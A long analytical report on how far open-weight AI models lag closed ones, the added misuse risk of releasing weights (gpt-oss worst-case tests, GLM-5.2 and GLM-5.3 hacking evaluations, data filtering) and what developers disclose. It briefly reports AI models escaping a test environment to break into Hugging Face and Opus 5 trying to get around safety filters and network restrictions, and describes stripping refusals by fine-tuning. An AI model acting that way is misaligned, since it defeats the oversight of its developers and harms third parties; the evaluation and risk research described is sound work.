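| Cloutier and colleagues | Agent tasks | GPT-5.2 | At most 6 months |
| AISI | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The longest lag for the same model is twice the shortest. Lags here tend to be longer on long tasks than on short ones, but the tasks also differ in the other skills they require. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test in which models look at photos of half-built IKEA furniture and reason about its assembly. Open models were about seven months behind on this test.

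Public benchmark scores can also overstate a model's general ability if the questions end up in its training data or if developers train it on similar tasks to raise the score. Epoch reports evidence that open models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, and suspects that developers of open models work harder to raise their public scores.

Results from 17 benchmarks suggest that the measured gap depends heavily on whether a benchmark is public or private. In the first half of 2026, open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. The calculation divides each benchmark into score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching a level and the first open model reaching it. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example,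 reached several levels in September 2024 that DeepSeek R1 reached 4.3 months later.

However, some of the private benchmarks were not completely private. OpenAI had access to part of one, and the organisers of two others had sent their questions to closed models through an API. If this exposure raised the closed models' scores, the lag measured on private tests is longer than the real one. The true figure is probably between the two ranges, and perhaps nearer the private one for work that is not much like a benchmark.

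Faulty hosting can also make open models look worse than they are. A tester who wants to keep questions secret may avoid the developer's own API and use another company that promises not to store them. That company has to set up the model itself, and a software bug or wrong setting can lower the model's scores without anyone noticing. Many entries in Epoch's table come from models on outside hosts such as Together and Fireworks, and AISI also avoided the open developers' own services. Cloutier and colleagues tried to limit the problem by running open models with the software, hardware and settings in use at release.

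Unreleased models, by contrast, can make the lag longer than it looks. The lag is usually counted from a closed model's release, but the developer may have had the model for months by then. Cloutier and colleagues point out that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They assume Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would mean it had the model for 114 days before Fable 5 came out. Counting from the end of training would then add almost four months to an open model's lag behind Fable 5, minus any time the open developer spent preparing its own release.

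The end date can also be ambiguous. Zhipu offered GLM-5.3 on its servers two weeks before anyone could download it. The later date is the right one for judging what people can do without the developer's control, but a comparison of the two companies' technical progress should use the earlier one.

### Is the lead shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues found that open developers took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. But this trend covers only three eras, and it depends on which model marks the start of each. The catch-up time fell from 8.5 months to 4.8, close to half, if the agent era began with Opus 4.5, but only to six months if it began with GPT-5.2.

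Such a trend can be misleading. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the lags on the Artificial Analysis index since 2024, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. But when Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was just under five months and hardly changed over the whole period. Much of the models' total improvement had been in coding, so an index that weights coding heavily can show open models catching up when they are as far behind as before in other areas. On 3 December itself, Raschka found that the best open model was three months behind.

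Even the starting point of a trend depends on the test. In yaroslavvb's calculation, DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, had the longest lag, at 9.8 months, and the lag has mostly been shorter since. In Epoch's May table, the same model is only 3.5 months behind o1-preview, the first closed model to reach its level. Cloutier and colleagues judged it about equal to GPT-4o, which had come out seven and a half months earlier. On the 17 public and private benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. One reason for the disagreement is that old models mostly score very low on the Artificial Analysis index, which uses today's hard tests, so small differences can change which closed model an open one appears to match.

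The increase in Epoch's estimate from three months to four is too small to settle whether the gap is widening. The first figure is an average over almost three years, and the second covers five months. Epoch also recalculates its scale as new results come in, so scores from its October 2025 and May 2026 tables cannot be compared directly. OpenAI's o3 had 144 points in the first table and 147 in the second.

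AISI found that open models' lag in hacking had narrowed from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 to 4 to 7 months. Barry's later figure of 6 to 7 months could mean that the lag has widened again, or only that the tests were different. The lag can also grow while open models are improving, if closed models suddenly jump ahead. Suppose closed models leap ahead in April, and an open model in June matches the best closed model of February, a lag of four months. If a better open model in August still falls short of the April leap, it matches the best closed model of March at most, so the lag is at least five months.

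Most of these estimates of the gap for 2026 are between three and seven months, and they show no clear upward or downward trend. They give little support to policies that assume open models will soon catch up or that closed developers will pull away.

### Computing power

Closed developers usually train their models with more computing power. The extra computing power lets them use larger models and more data, try more ideas before the main training run, and do more of the trial-and-error training that improves reasoning and performance on long tasks. US export controls also make it harder for Chinese open developers to buy the best chips.

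Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations. By its estimates, DeepSeek V4 Pro, released eight months later, took 9.7 × 10²⁴, about one-seventh as many, and xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶, about 50 times as many as V4 Pro. Epoch labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative and has none for the main 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so its table cannot show whether the difference has grown.

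More computing power does not guarantee a better model. Grok 4 used more than seven times as much as GPT-5 but scored lower. Epoch has firmer figures for DeepSeek V3, which came out five months after Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and scored four points higher, even though Llama used more than 11 times as much computing power.

Developers who come second can reach a given level of capability with much less computing power. GPT-5 was the first closed model to reach the level of Kimi K2.5, an open model released 5.7 months later, in January 2026. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 needed about one-eleventh as much computing power as GPT-5.

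If less computing power were the whole explanation, the lag should have been much longer. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for any given level to a third each year. A developer with one-eleventh as much would then need more than two years to catch up, because

log 11 / log 3 ≈ 2.2.

The actual lag was less than six months, so either methods improved much faster than that or Moonshot had other help. Open developers can learn from published research and from seeing what closed models can do, and some may also train on closed models' outputs. Part of the catch-up may not be real, if developers trained their models specifically to score well on the tests.

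Computing power therefore helps explain why closed developers usually reach a new level of capability first, but it explains much less about how long open developers take to match them. Tighter limits on chips could delay the next open model but would do little to stop its developers from using methods they already know.

### When a few months matter

A short lead is most valuable when success depends on being ahead of someone else. A bank's security team wants to find a flaw before an attacker does, and a laboratory gains little by being the second to solve a famous problem.

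For other work, the gap depends on the task. In Mozilla's September comparison, which relies mostly on tests that developers ran themselves, Kimi K3 ranked ahead of all closed models at building websites. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, it scored 88.3, compared with 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. It trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 at resolving real software problems, 81.2 to 86.6.

Closed models had a clearer advantage in professional work that experts grade. Fable 5 led Kimi K3 there by 92 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. On the usual version of that scale, a 92-point lead means that Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons:

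1 / (1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 0.63.

A law firm might pay for that difference on an important contract, but Kimi K3 would still produce the better answer more than a third of the time. The difference was larger for very long documents. When models had to find several facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%.

Mozilla calculated that the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could. It concluded that people needed a closed model only for tasks of roughly 8 to 12 hours, because open models could also do shorter tasks and no model could do longer ones. This understates the value of the lead, since the limits are based on models succeeding only half the time. A company that needs a job done reliably would want a better model even for tasks well below those limits. The best public models can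 now handle tasks of up to 27 hours, so the range that only closed models can do has probably moved upwards.

Only 17% of developers in the survey by Mozilla and SlashData named insufficient performance as a challenge in using open models, well below the share who named infrastructure costs. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, about twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their agent tests, but SemiAnalysis's own staff preferred Fable 5 for daily work. This was partly because Anthropic had built better tools around it, and tests of the model alone do not measure that advantage.

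For translating letters, sorting customer complaints and summarising ordinary reports, improvement beyond a certain quality makes little difference. Once an open model reaches that quality, price and privacy matter more than having the most capable model. A programmer who reads every change before accepting it also gains less from a model that can work alone for a day. Some of these users do not even need the best open model. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance from a year earlier or less.

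## How much danger open weights add

An open model can be highly capable and still add little danger, if attackers could already do most of the same things without it. They have search engines, hacking software, older open models and some access to closed ones. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to all of these:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

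*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for assessing how much danger open weights add, and many later risk analyses draw on it. Its 25 contributors came mostly from universities and non-profits, but some worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative.

### Six steps

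The method looks at one kind of misuse at a time and has six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Find out how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, compared with existing tools or with a closed model.
5. Ask how easily people could build new defences.
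6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Developers often test a model without first describing the attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that they should start with this description, and suggests six attributes for it: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model that helps a lone amateur may be useless to a state laboratory, and vice versa.

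Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples, one of which was the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had automated tools for this, and defenders could run the same tools and pay outsiders to report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model, and they judged the marginal risk low.

The other example was fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software had made these possible for years, but people could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and others could then use the fine-tuned models without any skill. The models ran on ordinary laptops and even phones, so nobody could realistically withdraw them. Here the marginal risk was considerable and good defences were hard to find, although websites could still remove the images and the models made to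 produce them.

The first judgement has not held up well. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Some models can now find and exploit flaws better than almost any human expert, so anyone relying on the 2024 conclusion has to repeat the analysis first.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps of their framework and found six of the studies incomplete. They said these studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the danger, but did not say that the studies were wrong. They acknowledged that the framework does not weigh a release's risks against its benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

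### An example with invented numbers

Suppose attackers try to break into hospital networks 1,000 times a year, and a new open model would let them succeed 8% of the time. The numbers in this example are invented. The harm the release adds depends on what attackers could use without it.

| What attackers could already use | Break-ins without the release | Break-ins with the release | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
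| Older tools that succeed 2% of the time | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| The same tools and a well-guarded closed model | 44 | 86 | 42 |
| Another open model that succeeds 7.5% of the time | 75 | 80 | 5 |

In the second row, the closed model succeeds 10% of the time, but its filters and account bans stop 70% of attempts. Attackers then fall back on the older tools, so the number of break-ins without the release is

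1,000 × (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%) = 44.

With the release, they can use the open model for the attempts that the closed developer blocks:

1,000 × (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 8%) = 86.

If the closed model's safeguards stopped only 10% of attempts, the release would add 6 break-ins instead of 42. The danger open weights add therefore depends partly on how well closed developers guard their models.

Hospitals could also change the result by using the new model to find and fix flaws. If this halved the attackers' success rate to 4%, the release would add 20 break-ins in the first row rather than 60.

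Small additions can also accumulate. If ten models in a row each add five break-ins, none looks dangerous compared with the one before, but together they add 50. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn about this in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out the worst that someone could do with the model (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Other developers had usually reported how often their open models refused dangerous requests. But an attacker can train a downloaded model further, so the OpenAI researchers modified gpt-oss themselves before testing it. They assumed the attacker was a skilled group that could spend more than $1 million on computing but could not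 build a comparable model from scratch.

OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which did little damage to its other abilities. The company then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It did not release the modified versions.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" capability in both areas. A model rates High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It was still far worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On further tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about as well as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about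 as well as the unmodified gpt-oss.

The model's hacking ability improved even less. OpenAI trained it on 264 challenges of the kind used in hacking competitions, but its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In five simulated networks, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss succeeded without hints. They failed mostly for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

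OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company then published the weights.

These tests were much more demanding than counting refusals, but they could have missed the worst case. The training data were limited and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and attackers might build better tools around the model. On the other hand, Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open models the same extra training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

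Zhang points out that on one biology test in the study, the best open and closed models all scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. If several models are already that good, a new one can add little risk beyond theirs and still be useful to an attacker. For the same reason, Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers look at a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

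### GLM-5.2

By the summer of 2026 open models had become much better at hacking. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own servers and compared it with leading closed models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes two main hacking tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and measures how far the model gets towards taking control. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult hacking challenges.

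| Model | Access | ExploitBench score | CTF-Archive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% | 71% |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% | 48% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | No score | 32% (estimate) |

GLM-5.2 was clearly weaker than the closed models, in line with the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI found. But CAISI switched off the closed models' filters for these tests to measure everything the models could do. An ordinary attacker would have had to get past those filters first, so the scores understate what GLM-5.2 added for them. For an attacker who had already downloaded V4 Pro, the improvement was perhaps seven points.

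CAISI tested safeguards separately, with the closed models' filters back on. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used published tricks to get around refusals. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop exploits without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI graded the detail of these answers, not their accuracy, so the biology results do not show that GLM-5.2 would help anyone make a weapon.

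CAISI tested the model only as Zhipu published it, without removing its refusals, and calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### GLM-5.3

Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was a much bigger step. In the company's own tests, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known vulnerabilities, and beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it came third behind those two among the models Zhipu tested, Axios reported. The CyberGym result may overstate GLM-5.3's lead over Fable 5, because the public version of Fable 5 passes many cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. But Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at producing attack code.

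According to Axios, Zhipu achieved this through additional training alone, including practice on cybersecurity tasks in controlled environments. OpenAI had gained almost nothing from similar practice with gpt-oss a year earlier. The two cases differ in many ways, including the base model and probably the amount of training, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that a model's hacking ability is near its limit when its developer publishes it.

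Because GLM-5.3 relied on additional training, it also added more risk from some attackers than from others. A government with enough chips and experts could have trained GLM-5.2 further itself, because that model's weights had been public since June. A small criminal group could not have done so, but it got the benefit of Zhipu's training for free.

Anthropic, which called GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk in September, also found the model's safeguards weak. Weak safeguards mainly help attackers who could not have removed the model's refusals themselves. Anthropic's own Mythos models are a useful comparison because the company considered their less restricted form too dangerous for general release. The closer GLM-5.3 is to them in capability, the more its publication helps people whom Anthropic would never have approved for access. It helps them less if GLM-5.3 is closer to the closed models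 already available to the public.

### Protections that survive release

Publishing the weights weakens some protections much more than others.

| Protection | What happens to it after release |
|---|---|
| Filters, monitoring and account bans | Anyone running a private copy can do without them |
| Trained refusals | They come with the weights, but users can remove them |
| Filtering of the training data | The model still lacks the missing knowledge, unless someone teaches it |
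| Training that makes a model hard to modify | It raises the cost of harmful changes but cannot rule them out |
| Removal from download sites | It stops some casual users, but not people who already have a copy |
| Defences outside the model | They work as before |

Filtering the training data is the most promising protection built into the model. Developers remove dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it, whereas a model that refuses a request may still have the knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can be ten times as effective as defences added after training at preventing people from fine-tuning a model for harm, but may also remove useful abilities.

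OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It filtered dangerous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cuts. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini in biology. But gpt-oss could still learn from the data that remained in the halved datasets, so this result does not show that a more thorough filter would fail.

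*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on filtering training data. Filtering seems to work when developers remove a whole scientific field, but to work poorly for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as toxic language. One method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, although it also removed many harmless documents.

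Filtering will probably help less against hacking than against biological weapons, because defenders and attackers both need a model that can find vulnerabilities. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem. Even in biology, a model with web access may be able to look up the information that filtering removed. OpenAI found that web browsing substantially improved models' results on its biology tests.

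Defences outside the model do not have this problem, because they do not depend on which model an attacker uses. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. Hospitals can require a second proof of identity at login, and can keep backups offline so they can recover from an attack without paying a ransom. However, Bengio and colleagues note that there is little evidence of how well most such measures work against AI-enabled attacks.

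### What attackers have done

Tests measure what a model can do, which may differ a great deal from the harm people cause with it. The clearest harm from open weights so far comes from image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The early warning about fake sexual images has therefore proved much more accurate than the reassuring judgement about software vulnerabilities.

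The evidence on hacking was thin until recently. When GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, an analyst at the security company Halcyon said that criminals could use it to write phishing emails and fraud scripts on their own computers, so they would no longer need to buy malicious chatbots or stolen API keys from other criminals. But another researcher thought that many of the AI-written attack tools seen so far were not very good, and that few attackers had the skill to use AI on a large scale (both quoted in Axios, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). On 22 September, Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026).

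Two months later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software originally built for companies to test their own defences, which lets AI agents run a break-in. The agency said they combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The most prominent of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

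*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold inside a network. This is evidence of real harm, but it does not show how much came from open weights. The NCSC's explanation cites both open models and resold access to closed ones. Without the open models, some attackers would have paid a reseller. The rise began soon after Zhipu published GLM-5.3 on 28 August, but that could be a coincidence, and attackers may have discovered better software for running the models.

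None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, and the AI agents used hacking tools that typical attackers could already get. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In the invented hospital example, attackers with the old tools succeeded 2% of the time. If cheap AI let them make 5,000 attempts instead of 1,000 at the same success rate, break-ins would rise from 20 to 100, more than the 80 they would achieve in 1,000 attempts with the better model.

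An attacker who tries familiar flaws on thousands of targets may need only a cheap model that is already public. This weakens the case for restricting only the strongest models. Organisations can protect themselves from such attacks by fixing known flaws promptly, however the next model is released.

### Misuse of closed models and help for defenders

Criminals use resellers and stolen API keys to get access to closed models despite the developers' rules. Closed models have also been involved in more serious attacks, including the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models. Developers of closed models can at least ban the accounts they catch breaking the rules.

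Open weights can also make closed models less safe. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers may study an open model without being monitored, find weaknesses that similar closed models share, and use them to get past the closed developer's safeguards.

Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in to its systems after closed models refused to help. Zhipu says its models have found more than 1,000 critical or high-severity flaws, some in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. It presents the release of GLM-5.3 as an "open shield" for network defenders.

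But attackers can often act sooner than defenders. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's AI agent can fail many times with little consequence, while a mistake by a hospital's agent could shut down equipment that patients need. Kapoor and colleagues were more optimistic in 2024, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems and can look for signs of an attack at machine speed. According to Zhang, early surveys of experts suggest that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

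### What experts conclude

Bengio and colleagues conclude that open models spread the benefits of AI and make research easier, but that their safeguards are easier to remove, their use is harder to monitor and their release is irreversible. They do not recommend for or against open weights in general, but say the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. They say that before releasing any open model, developers should run the tests they would run on a closed one and also test what happens when someone modifies the open model. They found too little evidence to judge how well technical protections for open models work in practice.

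The report describes marginal risk as a useful approach that is difficult to apply. Its writing group included Kapoor and Bommasani, who led the 2024 paper. Experts who disagree about open weights can agree on the concept and still choose different baselines. For example, GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but it may be only slightly better than a closed model that criminals can rent from a reseller.

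Experts also disagree about what a developer should have to prove. Brooks, who argued for opening frontier models, wants governments to restrict a release only when they have confident evidence of unacceptable risk. Zhang reports that the AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Anthropic acknowledged the same month that it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. If closed developers cannot prove that their models are safe, requiring such proof from open developers would amount to a ban on capable open models. But if governments wait for confident evidence of harm, the weights may have been public for months by the time it arrives.

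*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* concludes that the model's launch gave credibility to both sides of the argument. Now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, another open model of similar ability would add little risk, at least in hacking. The first open model to match the less restricted Mythos 5 could add much more, because it would give every attacker abilities that Anthropic has offered only to approved users. Zhipu's founder, Jie Tang, said in June that the company would probably have an open model to rival Fable before the end of 2026.

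## What papers and system cards disclose

Most of what outsiders know about a model's training and risks comes from documents that its developer wrote, even when the weights are public.

### Five kinds of document

| Document | What outsiders learn | Who chooses the contents | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | One method or experiment in detail | The researchers and their employer, sometimes with peer reviewers | The reasoning, and the results if the code, data or model is public |
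| Technical report | How the developer designed and trained a model, and how it scored | The developer | The design and many of the scores, if the weights are public |
| System card | Safety tests, safeguards and known faults | The developer, above a legal minimum in some places | Public benchmarks and ordinary refusals, through the app or API |
| Safety framework | Which capabilities the developer considers dangerous, and what it will do about them | The developer, above a legal minimum in some places | Whether later system cards follow it, and what changed between versions |
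| Incident report | What went wrong and what the developer did next | The developer or the victim | Very little, unless someone else involved publishes another account |

Companies usually put their papers and technical reports online without outside review. One exception is the paper on DeepSeek's R1, which the journal Nature published in September 2025. DeepSeek added details about the model's training data and safety in response to the reviewers.

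A developer writes its safety framework before it knows how its next model will perform, so readers can later compare its decisions with its promises. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It crosses the second if it could replace the few leading experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a closed model released that July, Anthropic treats the model as past the first threshold but not the second. Readers can follow Anthropic's reasoning, but the thresholds contain no numbers, and the company concedes that it is hard to be sure whether a model has crossed the first.

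A company can also rewrite its framework when it becomes inconvenient. WKNO's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that an outside review found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

A company can report only the parts of an incident for which it has evidence. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face could describe what the intruder did in its systems, but only OpenAI could explain how its models got out of their test environment. Incident reports can also change a developer's view of its own models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published that September, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, from very low to low after disclosures of incidents.

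### DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Opus 5

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is DeepSeek's technical report on an open-weight model. Comparing it with the system card for Opus 5 shows how differently two leading developers decide what to publish.

| Subject | DeepSeek's technical report | Anthropic's system card |
|---|---|---|
| Size and design | 1.6 trillion parameters in the larger model, with the number of layers and the equations | Neither |
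| Amount of training data | 33 trillion tokens for the larger model | Not disclosed |
| Sources of training data | Types only, such as web pages, code and scientific papers | Types only, plus the name of the company's web crawler |
| Training method | Detailed settings, problems and fixes | A general description |
| Tests of ability | Results on public and internal tests | Results on public and internal tests |
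| Tests of misuse and safety | No section on them | More than 100 of about 190 pages |

DeepSeek gives enough detail for outsiders to work out things it does not state. Training takes roughly six calculations for each token and each parameter in use. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger model, uses 49 billion of its parameters at a time, so its main training run took about

6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations.

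This matches Epoch AI's estimate. Nobody can do the same sum for Opus 5, because Anthropic publishes neither number.

DeepSeek also reports that training repeatedly became unstable. It found two techniques that prevented this, although it admits that it does not fully understand why they work. Other developers can try both techniques. Outsiders can download the model and repeat its public benchmarks, but they cannot repeat DeepSeek's internal test of 30 programming tasks from its engineers' work. On that test, V4-Pro solved 67% of the tasks and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved 70%.

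Anthropic discloses far more about how its model can fail. It reports that Opus 5 invents facts slightly more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and often answers confidently when unsure. During internal use, the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions. Anthropic says these attempts, along with rarer problems such as trying to access a service illegitimately, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. Outsiders can look for invented facts through the API but cannot see the internal logs. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, although the UK's AI Security Institute and others contributed some.

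Even without access to the evidence, readers can find weak arguments. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's November system card, disputes the company's reasoning about one way a highly autonomous model might cause harm. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, readers also found the paragraph that revealed Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research. The card's list of changes shows that Anthropic revised its description of the limits two days after publication. Without the paragraph in the card, users might have taken much longer to notice the limits.

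DeepSeek and Anthropic each spend less than a page on where their training data came from, and a novelist could not tell from either document whether the company had used her books.

Developers of open models can publish serious safety research too, as OpenAI did when it tested the worst that attackers could do with gpt-oss. DeepSeek's silence on misuse is therefore a choice rather than a consequence of releasing the weights.

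### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have compared developers' disclosures since 2023. The third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and safeguards, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does after release.

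Each indicator is worth one point. Companies earn points for disclosure, not good conduct, so publishing alarming safety test results earns as much as publishing reassuring ones. A company that lacks the information can sometimes earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that has it.

The researchers contacted 23 companies and asked each to write a report on its flagship model. Seven did. The team wrote reports on six other companies from public information, with help from an AI agent. On average, the agent found information the team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information the team had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so people checked everything it found.

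Two researchers then separately scored every answer. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could challenge their scores or supply more information, which raised the scores by almost ten points on average.

| Company | Model | Access | Who wrote the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 |
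| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Researchers | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Researchers | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Researchers | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | Researchers | 18 |
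| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |

The five open developers averaged 50 points and the eight closed ones 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. The other three open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, and their open models are much more influential. The median open developer scored 32, below the closed developers' median of 37. You therefore can't predict much about what else a company will disclose from the fact that it publishes its weights.

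The scores for individual subjects fit the contrast between DeepSeek's report and Anthropic's system card, although they concern older models. DeepSeek earned 44% of the points for computing power, and Anthropic earned none. Anthropic earned 80% of the points for safeguards built into the model, and DeepSeek earned 20%. Neither scored well on training data.

Companies also disclosed more about what their models could do than about what harm they might cause. Twelve of the 13 published tests of their models' abilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Only IBM released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers could not tell how much of a high score came from memorised answers.

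### What the falling average means

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, which the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), rounds to 41 and the paper's summary gives as 40. Much of the 17-point drop comes from changes in how the Index works and which companies it covers.

Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers added 55 new ones and adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of its model's abilities, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically tried to improve in training.

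The set of companies scored also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the Index for the first time and averaged less than 22 points. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only five or six points, from about 55 to 49.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, while those whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because a company can use its report to reveal things it has never published, and because a company unwilling to write one may be more secretive anyway. DeepSeek and Alibaba might therefore have scored higher if they had written reports, though how much higher is unknown.

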